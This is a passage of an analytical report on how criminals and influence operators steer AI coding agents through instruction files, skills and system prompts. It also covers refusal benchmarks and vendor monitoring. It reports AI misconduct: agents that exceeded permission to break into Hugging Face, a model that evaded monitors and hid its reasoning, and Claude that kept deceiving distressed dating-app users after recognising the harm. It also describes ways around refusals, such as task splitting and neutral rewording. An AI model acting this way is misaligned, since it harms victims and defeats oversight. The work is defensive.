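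This is weaker evidence for the chat-turn hypothesis than it first appears. The model had the aim in front of it each time and apparently carried on, but the stated aim is political. Several Arab governments have banned the Muslim Brotherhood, people campaign against it lawfully, and a model that refused to help anyone who opposed it would be taking sides. The harm came from the methods. The operator built a front organisation by copying the identity of a real Swiss one, ran the fake accounts, and had Claude write UN testimony for two speakers who would appear to be independent. Anthropic doesn't say that the doctrine file described any of this. The operator also instructed that neither speech could mention the UAE, which was a much clearer warning than the mission statement, wherever the instruction appeared.

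If "embedded inside the system's setup" means that the doctrine was in the system prompt, it ranked above anything a user typed. Claude would then have had more reason to obey it than a CLAUDE.md file, which arrives as a user message. The case would therefore fit the explanation that Claude obeyed the doctrine at least as well as the idea that models neglect text outside the chat.

Anthropic gives two accounts of how far the operation got. In its list of trends, it refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says that delivery was the goal and that it can't confirm whether the testimonies reached their intended audience. The case study is more specific and more cautious, so it seems safer to rely on.

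### Memory files in influence work

Anthropic presents GTG-84002 as part of a trend toward running influence operations from persistent memory files instead of individual prompts. Operators reused written doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, gave their agents lists of banned words, and shared files of approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. One operator was building a course to teach the method.

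The most complete example is GTG-84006, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members used a shared agent platform called "Viktor", where each workspace had its own long-term memory files. Members added to these files over time, and the agent could keep producing material without anyone directing each session. One member loaded the organisation's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

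In the most intrusive part of the operation, a member had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that AI was involved. Anthropic reports no refusal in this case either. Memory files supplied the background to these operations but not always the most harmful request, since the member seems to have told the agent directly to assume the activist's identity.

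Shared files can coordinate people as well as models. Anthropic observes that the people producing content did not need to work together, or even know one another, because the central setup kept their output consistent. Much like sub-agents, each did a small part of a plan that somebody else had written.

The word "increasingly" calls for some caution, because Anthropic gives no count for earlier years and describes memory or doctrine files in any detail in only two of its nine influence cases. An operator in Bangladesh put the standing instructions into a program that requested fabricated news in fixed batches. Another in Kenya simply asked Claude for 50 tweets at a time. As far as Anthropic reports, some of the largest break-ins did not depend on elaborate written methods either. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group often gave the agent a stolen credential and a general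 goal, then let it work out the rest. In one such breach, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

### Skills in surveillance, and where Claude refused

In a separate appendix, Anthropic lists skills that threat actors developed for their workflows. The case studies describe skills used in police surveillance and propaganda, as well as in the Russian phishing and the Chinese search for software flaws.

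A Chinese municipal cyber police unit, one of three linked users that Anthropic calls GTG-14021, combined Claude Code with custom skills to monitor public opinion. The agent extracted material from web pages, queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. Anthropic doesn't report that Claude refused any of this work. Another of the three, apparently a police academy student, asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user tried a different prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

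The model resisted a direct request, at least at first, and apparently didn't resist a pipeline run from skills. The chat-turn hypothesis predicts this, but the requests differed in content as well as location. Asking for a list of citizens to suppress is plainly harmful, whereas marketing departments also collect and summarise posts.

The same problem affects GTG-34007, two Iranian surveillance units with 16 accounts between them. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. A separate user working alongside one unit turned Claude's custom skills into a system for cloning the voices of three Iranian writers. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected to the cloning.

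Anthropic gives a refusal rate in only one of these cases. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian actor building malware through free accounts on the Claude.ai website. If this means ten actual requests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions, but Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for those sessions, which would have been the more useful figure.

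Some operators got past objections by changing a few words, without needing a standing file. In a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, Claude flagged that a scheme for scoring radio staff rewarded political loyalty. The operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia used Claude Code to build dashboards for its fake accounts. When Claude refused requests, the company negotiated milder wording.

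In one fraud case, standing instructions steered Claude in a set of dating apps rather than in a coding agent. GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio, used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones over two weeks in April 2026. The conversations came to about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each real person. Users had been told that everyone on the apps was human. The instructions were in a system prompt, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

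The prompt gave some reason to suspect fraud, although Anthropic says it read like an ordinary role-play product and that the deception wasn't visible from inside any exchange. By Anthropic's own account, the prompt told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. These instructions didn't prove fraud, since companion apps whose users know they are talking to software may also tell a character to stay in role.

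In a few samples, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still followed its standing instructions and answered in character. In some of these conversations, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Inattention can't explain these replies, which are what the obedience explanation predicts. If project files sometimes have the same effect in coding agents, training a model to read them more carefully would solve only part of the problem.

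### How much rests on Anthropic's word

The 2026 misuse reports from OpenAI and Google add less about instruction files. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces its February report, stresses that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use more than one company's models. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises cases of romance scams, fake legal services, influence campaigns and state-linked harassment. These cases mostly involve text for people to read, so they are of little use for comparison with an intrusion run by an agent.

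Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on its security staff's work at breached organisations as well as on misuse of its Gemini models, which gives it a wider view than a model vendor that sees only its own accounts. It describes attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. Larsen (2026), a member of the team, says in a summary titled *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the group had found the first criminal use of a previously unknown software flaw where it believed AI had helped to write the exploit.

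The closest match to the coding-agent cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group is QUIETVAULT, malware it described in 2025. QUIETVAULT steals programmers' credentials, then uses a prompt written by the attacker to make AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's computer search for more. Google has also studied malicious instruction files that outsiders plant for other people's agents to follow. In both cases, hostile text reaches an agent without its user's knowledge, so they are little evidence of how a model treats a criminal user.

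The public record of what attackers' files contain depends heavily on Anthropic. It is the only source for what GTG-2002 wrote in CLAUDE.md and for the skills, memory, scope files and doctrine of the four 2026 groups. The main exception is the breach of Mexican government agencies, where outsiders recovered material from the attacker's server. Anthropic chose the cases, interpreted the sessions and decided what to quote, and it was also reporting on how well its own product had behaved. The trade press has mostly repeated Anthropic's account, and neither CyberScoop nor The Next Web adds an independent check of the cases above.

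Some parts have outside support. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on how GTG-20006 reached hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, activity that Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. The research project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip behind the Central African case and independently confirmed who was involved. A tip from OpenAI led to the Kenyan case. This is good reason to believe that those operations happened, but it doesn't confirm what was in the instruction files, because researchers who study a victim's network or a social media campaign don't normally see the attacker's files.

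Anthropic says that none of the misuse involved its newest Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. That claim serves its commercial interest, because it sells those models as better protected. But Anthropic also admits that Claude complied across many sessions without intervention in one of the Chinese police cases, and a company mainly concerned with advertising its safeguards would probably have left that out.

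The larger gap is in operations that Anthropic can't see. In its 2025 account of GTG-1002, Anthropic said it could see only the use of Claude, but suggested that the pattern probably held for other advanced models. Instruction files make it easier for an attacker to switch from Claude to another model, since they are mostly plain text on the attacker's own computer. Banning an account doesn't delete them, and the attacker can give them to another company's agent or to a model on private hardware that no vendor monitors.

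## What experiments measure about refusal in agents

An experimenter can count every refusal and repeat a request with only one thing changed, which isn't possible with the real intrusions. Most experiments use short, invented tasks with no real victim, but they are still the best evidence on whether a model refuses the same harmful request in chat and as an agent, how well splitting a task gets around refusals, and whether a harmful instruction works better in a file than in a typed message.

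### The same harm in chat and through an agent

*AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark, gives a model simulated tools and asks it to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The score reflects ability as well as willingness, so a model that agrees to help but bungles the task scores lower than one that completes it. The developers kept 30% of the tasks private to keep them out of training data. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% without any jailbreak (a technique for getting past refusal training).

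BrowserART, also from 2024, compared chat with agent use. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% when it controlled a web browser. The browser figure rose to 100% when the researchers combined several jailbreaks.

The survey also covers two studies from 2025. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them when used alone. An agent that fails to refuse may still get stuck before doing the harm. Saha and colleagues tested coding agents, which are closer to the criminal cases. Putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the success rate of jailbreaks by 1.6 on average, and the rate reached about 75% in projects with several files. At most a third of the outputs were malicious code that ran as written. A novice might get little from the rest, but someone as experienced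 as the GTG-2002 extortionist could probably repair some of it.

In BrowserART's direct requests, the user openly asked for the harm, and the model complied far more often as an agent than in chat. This fits a broader version of the chat-turn hypothesis, in which refusal is tied to the format of the training examples and weakens when the format changes, but it does not show that models neglect files in particular.

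GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 are old models, and newer results make the gap harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave acceptable answers to 99.78% of prohibited single-message requests, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. In one of the tests in its system card (the report a company publishes on a model's abilities and safety), it refused only 77.80% of malicious requests in Claude Code. Having coding tools does not by itself explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in another Anthropic test that gave it such tools. The lower score must be due at least partly to the requests themselves, the rest of the Claude Code setup, or both.

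Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of the same 150 requests with tools available, so plenty of its refusals carried over from chat to tool use. The ones that didn't were probably in less obvious cases. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, argues from the model's system card that refusals learned in chat don't generalise to tool use, which seems too strong.

Refusal also persisted when an agent was asked to run influence operations. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.8 to run simulated social media campaigns, one to depress turnout for a candidate and one to inflame divisions within a country. The ordinary version refused essentially from the first turn, so Anthropic had to use a version with reduced safety training to measure what the model could do. The operator of GTG-84002, the pro-UAE influence campaign, apparently met no such refusals, but that operator's doctrine file gave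 a political aim that people can also pursue lawfully. A plainly prohibited aim seems to be enough to make a recent model refuse, even when it has tools and a long task.

### Claude Code with and without added instructions

Anthropic's main test for this kind of misuse gives the model Claude Code's standard tools. The version in the Opus 4.5 system card had 49 malicious requests, on topics such as malware, attacks that overload websites, and software for monitoring people without consent. Another 61 requests were harmless or dual-use (ones that both honest and malicious users might make), such as running network reconnaissance tools, testing a website for vulnerabilities, and analysing data from a penetration test. Anthropic ran each request ten times.

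It then repeated everything with both a system prompt containing extra instructions and a reminder, attached to the result of each file read, to consider whether the file was malicious. The table combines results from the Opus 4.5 card with those Anthropic later published for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, no safeguards | With both safeguards | Legitimate requests accepted, no safeguards | With both safeguards |
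|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 84.29% | 94.43% | 98.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |

The safeguards cut the number of malicious tests in which the model complied from about 109 to 13 for Opus 4.5, and from about 82 to 2 for Opus 4.6. Both safeguards only added text to what the models read, without retraining them, so the models must already have been able to recognise most of these requests as harmful. Without the added text, they often failed to act on that ability.

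The columns for legitimate work show that all five models accepted more honest requests with the added text. They would have refused more of them if the text had only made them warier. The text seems to have helped the models tell legitimate requests from prohibited ones, perhaps because it described permitted security work as well as prohibited work.

These figures fit the idea that refusal training doesn't carry over fully to agent sessions and that a reminder can make up much of the shortfall. They are much weaker evidence about project instruction files. Anthropic added the two safeguards together, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the gain came from the reminder about files. That reminder came with files the model opened with its file-reading tool. The main CLAUDE.md doesn't arrive that way, so the reminder presumably never accompanied it.

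The system prompt offers no protection if the attacker can remove it. Someone who uses Claude directly through Anthropic's API starts without the company's system prompt and can write their own. The scores without safeguards are the better guide to how often the model itself refuses in that kind of use.

#### How precise the rates are

Ten runs of one request tell researchers less than one run each of ten requests, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. If there are m requests with k runs each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same request, the effective number of independent tests is

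n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 49 requests and ten runs of each, the effective sample size is 490 if the runs are independent and 49 if every run of a request has the same result. The margin of error on Opus 4.5's 77.80% is about 4 percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second. The effect of the safeguards is large enough to distinguish from chance under either assumption, but the gap of about five points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might not be.

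The correlation also determines how much persistence would help an attacker. If a model has an 81% chance of refusing any request on each attempt, repeating a refused request will probably work before long. If a model always refuses the same 81% of requests and always accepts the rest, repeating a refused request won't work, though rewording it still might. Both models would get the same average score, and only a breakdown by request could distinguish them.

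### A test that keeps changing

By the time of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had increased the malicious set to 61 requests and was applying the Claude Code system prompt by default. It had also removed the file-read reminder because it had concluded that the reminder no longer gave a measurable security benefit for any model in Claude Code.

One explanation for that conclusion is that newer models judge file contents well enough without the reminder. Another is that the system prompt already has the same effect. A third is that few test requests put the decisive evidence in a file, so the reminder could rarely make a difference. Anthropic describes the test requests too generally to show which explanation is right, and only the first would be clear evidence against the idea that models neglect what they read in files.

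Later results come from the Opus 5 card and Anthropic's Transparency Hub. In the card, Anthropic again used the system prompt. The Hub summarises the company's safety tests in October (Anthropic, 2026).

| Where the result appears | Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 card | Sonnet 4.6 | 89.34% | 92.88% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 91.15% | 91.83% |
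| | Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 95.08% | 92.12% |
| Opus 5 card | Opus 4.8, scored again | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| | Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| | Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Transparency Hub | Haiku 4.5, scored again | 66.6% | 88.7% |
| | Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% |

The Hub also gives refusal rates of 88.5% for Mythos 5.1, 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 81.0% for Opus 5.5.

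Between the two cards that include Opus 4.8, its refusal rate fell by almost six points and its acceptance rate rose by almost eight. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation. Changes that large exceed most of the differences between models, so comparing scores across cards is a poor way to measure progress. For instance, Opus 5.5's lower score (81.0%, compared with 99.59% for Opus 4.6) doesn't establish that it is a step back.

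Haiku 4.5's results are also hard to compare. In 2025 it refused 69.39% of malicious requests without safeguards and 96.73% with them, and in October 2026 it refused 66.6%. The Hub says it tests models without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, but it isn't clear whether that excludes the Claude Code system prompt. If the prompt was missing, the comparable 2025 figure is 69.39% and the rate has changed little, but if it was present, the comparable figure is 96.73% and the newer test must be far harder for this model.

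Comparisons within one set of results are safer, and they show no steady rise in refusals from one model to the next. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are nearly tied. Sonnet 5 refused more than either, but it also refused far more legitimate work. Anthropic likewise reports in the summary of the Sonnet 5 card that the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

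Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model helped with permitted security work at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious requests at the lowest. The model seems more willing to comply overall, whereas the added text in the 2025 tests improved both scores. Anthropic might accept this trade-off because classifiers outside the model catch some of what it doesn't refuse, but the criminal cases show why the model's own refusals still matter when an outside check misses something.

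Two tests of misuse rank Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differently. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which one model plays a user and probes another, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested, including Sonnet 5. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5. The tests use different scenarios, and it is unclear which ranking, if either, applies to an intrusion that lasts several days.

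All these tests also assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model refuses partly because a request looks like a test, the published refusal rates are too high for real criminals, whose projects contain real companies and plausible clutter. The rates could also be too low, because a model that thinks no real victim exists may be less likely to refuse.

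### When the harm arrives in pieces

Each test request in the system cards contains enough information, at least in principle, to show what is wrong with it. The espionage group GTG-1002 instead gave many of its sub-agents tasks that honest testers also send. For such tasks, the most relevant figure in the system cards is the acceptance rate for legitimate work.

If an attack needs 20 such tasks and the model decides on each one independently, Opus 5, with an acceptance rate of 99.82%, would accept all 20 about 96% of the time (0.9982²⁰). Sonnet 5, with a rate of 91.55%, would do so about 17% of the time. The same odds apply to an honest tester with the same 20 tasks, so Sonnet 5 would also interrupt about five out of six legitimate projects. In practice, refusals probably cluster on a few kinds of request, and either user could reword a refused task. Even so, making a model more useful to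 honest testers also makes it more useful to an attacker who sends the same tasks.

A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of task splitting. It is more useful to measure how much closer the accepted pieces bring the attacker to the goal. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) does this with questions instead of intrusions. A model turns one question with several possible answers into a set of related questions that each make sense alone. A model then answers them without seeing the original.

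To show that splitting a task helps an attacker, a test has to measure at least three things: how well a weak model that refuses nothing does alone, how well it does with a stronger model's answers to the pieces, and how often the stronger model refuses the original question. The danger is greatest when the weak model fails alone, the stronger model refuses the original question, and the weak model succeeds with the stronger model's answers. If the weak model can already do the task alone, those answers add little, however readily the stronger model provides them.

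The design also shares a trade-off with real attacks, because adding information to a piece makes the answer more useful but can also reveal the purpose. Each piece must contain everything needed to answer it, since whoever answers it sees nothing else. An isolated factual question may need hardly any background, but sorting a stolen database needs more. Splitting therefore probably hides technical questions better than it hides the later stages of a break-in, though a benchmark built from questions can't test that.

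A harmful task can also look routine when nobody has split it up. Anthropic tests its models by giving them control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 4.7 refused 89.29% of these and Opus 4.8 only 81.70%, even though Opus 4.8 was better at refusing malicious requests in Claude Code. A gain in one agent setting evidently doesn't guarantee a gain in another. Anthropic attributes most of the drop to Opus 4.8's greater willingness to start a task without examining its purpose. For example, it was more likely to treat collecting public data as a plain technical job. Opus 5 then refused 93.75% of the tasks.

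Tests of a monitor that reads a whole series of tasks need to record when it raises the alarm as well as whether it does. A simple detection rate counts it as a success if the monitor recognises an attack at the nineteenth of 20 tasks, when the data may already be gone. The tests also need to include honest users working through long series of similar tasks, because a monitor whose only harmless test cases are unrelated everyday requests would look better than it is.

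### The same words in a different place

A proper test of the chat-turn hypothesis requires placing the same harmful instruction in a typed message and in a project file. Anthropic's published Claude Code rates are averages over a whole set of requests and are not broken down by where the instruction appeared. LayerX, a security company, reported in 2026 that a brief claim of permission in one project file was enough to get Claude Code to attack a deliberately vulnerable practice site, but it did not report testing the same claim in the chat.

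System prompts can also hold standing instructions, so tests of them provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 strongly resisted "knowingly cooperating with harmful system prompts" and wrote that these no longer seemed to be a significant route to misuse. Sonnet 5 later showed a minor regression on this measure compared with Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that a model can recognize and resist harmful instructions outside the chat. However, the Opus 4.5 finding covers only knowing cooperation, and a cover story is meant to hide the harmful purpose from the model.

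Prompt injection tests cover tool results, and recent models do very well on them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. On coding and computer tasks, the attacker succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. The same model complied with 15.7% of harmful coding requests from its user. The tests use different tasks and count success differently, so the ratio between the two rates means little. Still, Haiku 5.5 clearly pays attention to text outside the chat turn, though it may have learned to distrust only outsiders there, not its own user.

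#### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A controlled test would start with a few hundred requests that break the vendor's rules. Researchers would put each request, in identical words, in the typed message, the project instruction file, a skill or a tool result, using one location per session. Every session would include the same short typed line asking the agent to begin, because the agent needs a typed message to start even when the harmful instruction is elsewhere. Harmless text of equal length would fill the unused locations, so that the agent always read the same amount.

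The researchers would then vary the cover story separately, leaving it out, typing it in the message or putting it in the file. If the chat-turn hypothesis is right, the model should refuse less often when the harmful instruction moves from the message to the file, even with no cover story. If the model is instead too ready to believe claims of authorisation, adding the story should reduce refusals by about the same amount wherever it appears. To test for obedience, the researchers would keep the harmful request in the typed message and put only a general instruction to complete the user's tasks in the file. A drop in refusals would then suggest that the file's authority was overriding the model's judgement, provided that typing the same general instruction had a smaller effect.

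If an experiment puts the instruction in a skill, the researchers would have to confirm that the skill's full text had loaded. If the instruction is in a tool result, a model may ignore it because it came from an outsider and carry on with the user's task. That outcome should be counted separately from refusals, since combining them would make it seem that models recognise harm best in tool results.

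The test should run both with and without the vendor's system prompt. Opus 4.6 refused 99.59% of malicious requests with both safeguards on, which leaves almost no room for location to make a difference. The test should also record the step at which the model refused. A yes-or-no score treats an agent that stops at the second command, preventing most of the harm, the same as one that objects only to the ransom note, preventing very little.

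The number of requests matters more than the number of runs. For a conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two separate groups, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

independent requests, where p is the average refusal rate. If p is 85%, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 200 requests for each location. The 61 malicious requests in Anthropic's current set could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points. Putting every request in every location would lower the number needed, because the variation between easy and hard requests would then largely cancel out. Anthropic already has the requests, the agent and a way of scoring the answers, so it could run a first version at little extra cost.

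## Detection and access limits outside the model

Even the models with the best published refusal rates accept some harmful requests, and an attacker who splits a task into smaller requests may never send one that a model should refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also run checks outside the model, some on sessions in progress and others on patterns across an account's history. Both companies also reserve their strongest security functions for vetted customers.

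### Classifiers on what goes in and out

A classifier that reads inputs can stop a request before the model answers it. One that reads outputs can detect malware from the code itself, even when the user's typed message looked harmless. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time checks on each request that block prohibited activity, such as ransomware development or mass data theft.

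In an agent session, each request includes the whole conversation so far, so a classifier could in principle read the project instruction file and the results of earlier commands along with the latest message. Anthropic hasn't said how much of this text its classifiers use.

Neither company has published how many real attacks its classifiers stopped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the models' own refusals. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its normal production safeguards would have prevented its agents from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The agents exceeded their permission in that incident, and no criminal user was involved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in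 until a week after it happened.

Checking every step can interrupt honest users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, independently each time. It would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 50 steps and 39% of those with 500. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may stop legitimate work when an agent runs for a long time, or even when the task has no obvious connection to security. Repeated checks also improve detection, since a classifier that catches only 5% of harmful steps would catch at least one of 50 about 92% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so these estimates of interruption and detection are probably too high.

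### Probes that read the model's activations

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. In its simplest form it calculates

P(misuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at some point in the model, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples of harmful and harmless use.

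Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* describes probes that monitor Claude Opus 4.6 as it writes and flag possible misuse in real time. Anthropic was also expanding its ability to block traffic. OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

Probes could help when a model recognises harm but continues anyway. In the dating-app fraud, Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning and still answered in character. A probe might have raised an alarm there, because it doesn't depend on what the model decides to do. But if a sub-agent has received only an address and a scanning task, its activations contain nothing about the criminal behind the task for a probe to detect. A probe might also learn to detect the subject of hacking but miss the purpose, and so flag penetration testers too. Neither company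 has published detection or false-alarm rates for its probes on real traffic.

OpenAI also monitors the reasoning Astra writes out before acting, mainly to catch the model going beyond what it was permitted to do. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action, which offers little protection if the user is the criminal. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. That makes checks on the model's activations more valuable, since they don't rely on the model describing its plans.

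### Account histories, bans and shared indicators

When the suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen opened a new session after a refusal, the model had no record of the refusal, but the vendor may still have had one. Linking the two sessions would have justified treating the second request with more suspicion.

For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, Astra now refuses a broader range of security requests, and monitoring covers more context than it does for other users. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on the account. OpenAI hasn't published how often it wrongly assesses honest accounts as higher risk, or how many intrusions the change has prevented.

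Bans usually come too late for the first victim. Anthropic describes a 2026 intrusion that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Detecting GTG-1002 within two weeks was quick for an investigation, but two weeks is more than 100 times as long as the three-hour intrusion. A ban can still protect later victims, though Anthropic doesn't report how many banned users return under other names.

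Sharing indicators helps because each company may see only part of an operation, as in the Mexican breaches. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists attackers' network addresses, domains and malware names for several groups, which its report on GTG-1002 did not. Such indicators go out of date quickly, and the Russian group GTG-20006 had automated its system to rebuild malware whenever a security product recognised it. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya, which is the clearest published benefit of sharing.

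### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues compiled the largest public data set on this misuse from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The analysts chose those with enough detail to classify, summarised what each had done, and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK categories. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

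| What the account used a model for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or impairing security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines in a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Using remote-access services to do so | Under 1.5% |

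The common activities are mostly preparation for an attack. This makes detection somewhat easier for classifiers, because a request to disguise malware can look suspicious by itself. But the mix shifted towards work inside networks from the first half of the year to the second. Observations of account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while development of tools and other capabilities fell by 12%.

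Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the threat from the user, including how clear their intent was, how skilled they seemed and how hard they tried to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depended on how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and the last 30 on actual or potential impact. Claude graded technical skill from the prompts and tool use, while Anthropic's classifiers and investigators assessed the impact.

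Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), and the number of techniques correlated about as weakly with the full score (0.27). GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 using 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. It differed in having a framework that let Claude carry out one step after another. Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of behaviour, such as long runs of autonomous steps and decisions by the model about where to go next. Detecting these signals requires a view of the whole session, and often of several sessions.

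The strongest marker of risk was moving between machines. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This gap may be partly circular, since the scoring gives points for potential harm and moving between machines is harmful almost by definition. The scores also depend on the company's own classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could raise the average even if the attackers behaved the same.

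The sample likely underrepresents the attackers who were best at splitting up their work, who are the ones cross-session monitoring is most needed to find. An account that handled only a small, routine-looking part of an attack would be hard to detect, and might not leave enough detail to classify even if Anthropic banned it. The analysis also uses "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably, although GTG-1002 ran many accounts.

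### Verification in place of a typed claim

Under verified access, the vendor checks a person's identity or an organisation's credentials in advance, then loosens the safeguards on that account. This avoids relying on the model to judge authorisation during a conversation, when it has only the user's word.

In the earlier example, 90 testers and 10 criminals ask an agent to break into a live system. If 60 testers and one criminal pass an identity check, one of the 61 verified users (1.6%) is a criminal. The unverified group has 30 testers and nine criminals, so 23% of it is criminal. The check makes verified users easier to trust, but it also gives the vendor a reason to be stricter with unverified users, most of whom are honest.

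OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a programme in February. It illustrates the problem with a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing the software or someone planning to attack it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April OpenAI planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was focusing less on restricting the models and more on checking who used them.

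OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how access levels differ. The default model refuses to write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw, but the same model writes it for a verified user. When asked to run the attack on a live system, that model declines even for the verified user, while the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber goes ahead. The typed request contains no proof that the system's owner agreed. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber can be more permissive because OpenAI vetted the customer beforehand, not because of how the user justified the request.

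Both companies also withhold some capabilities from the general public:

- Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview publicly. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* reports that about 50 vetted organisations got access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.
- OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).
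- OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised version in November. It went first to selected customers in the "Red" tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which covers penetration testing and exploit development.

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for less extreme work that both attackers and defenders do. Guru and colleagues say the company now routes higher-risk requests of this kind through the program so that defenders can keep using the models.

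An identity check establishes who the customer is, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about the targets and the authorisation as well as the user. GPT-6 Cyber partly meets this need. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. The model also went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

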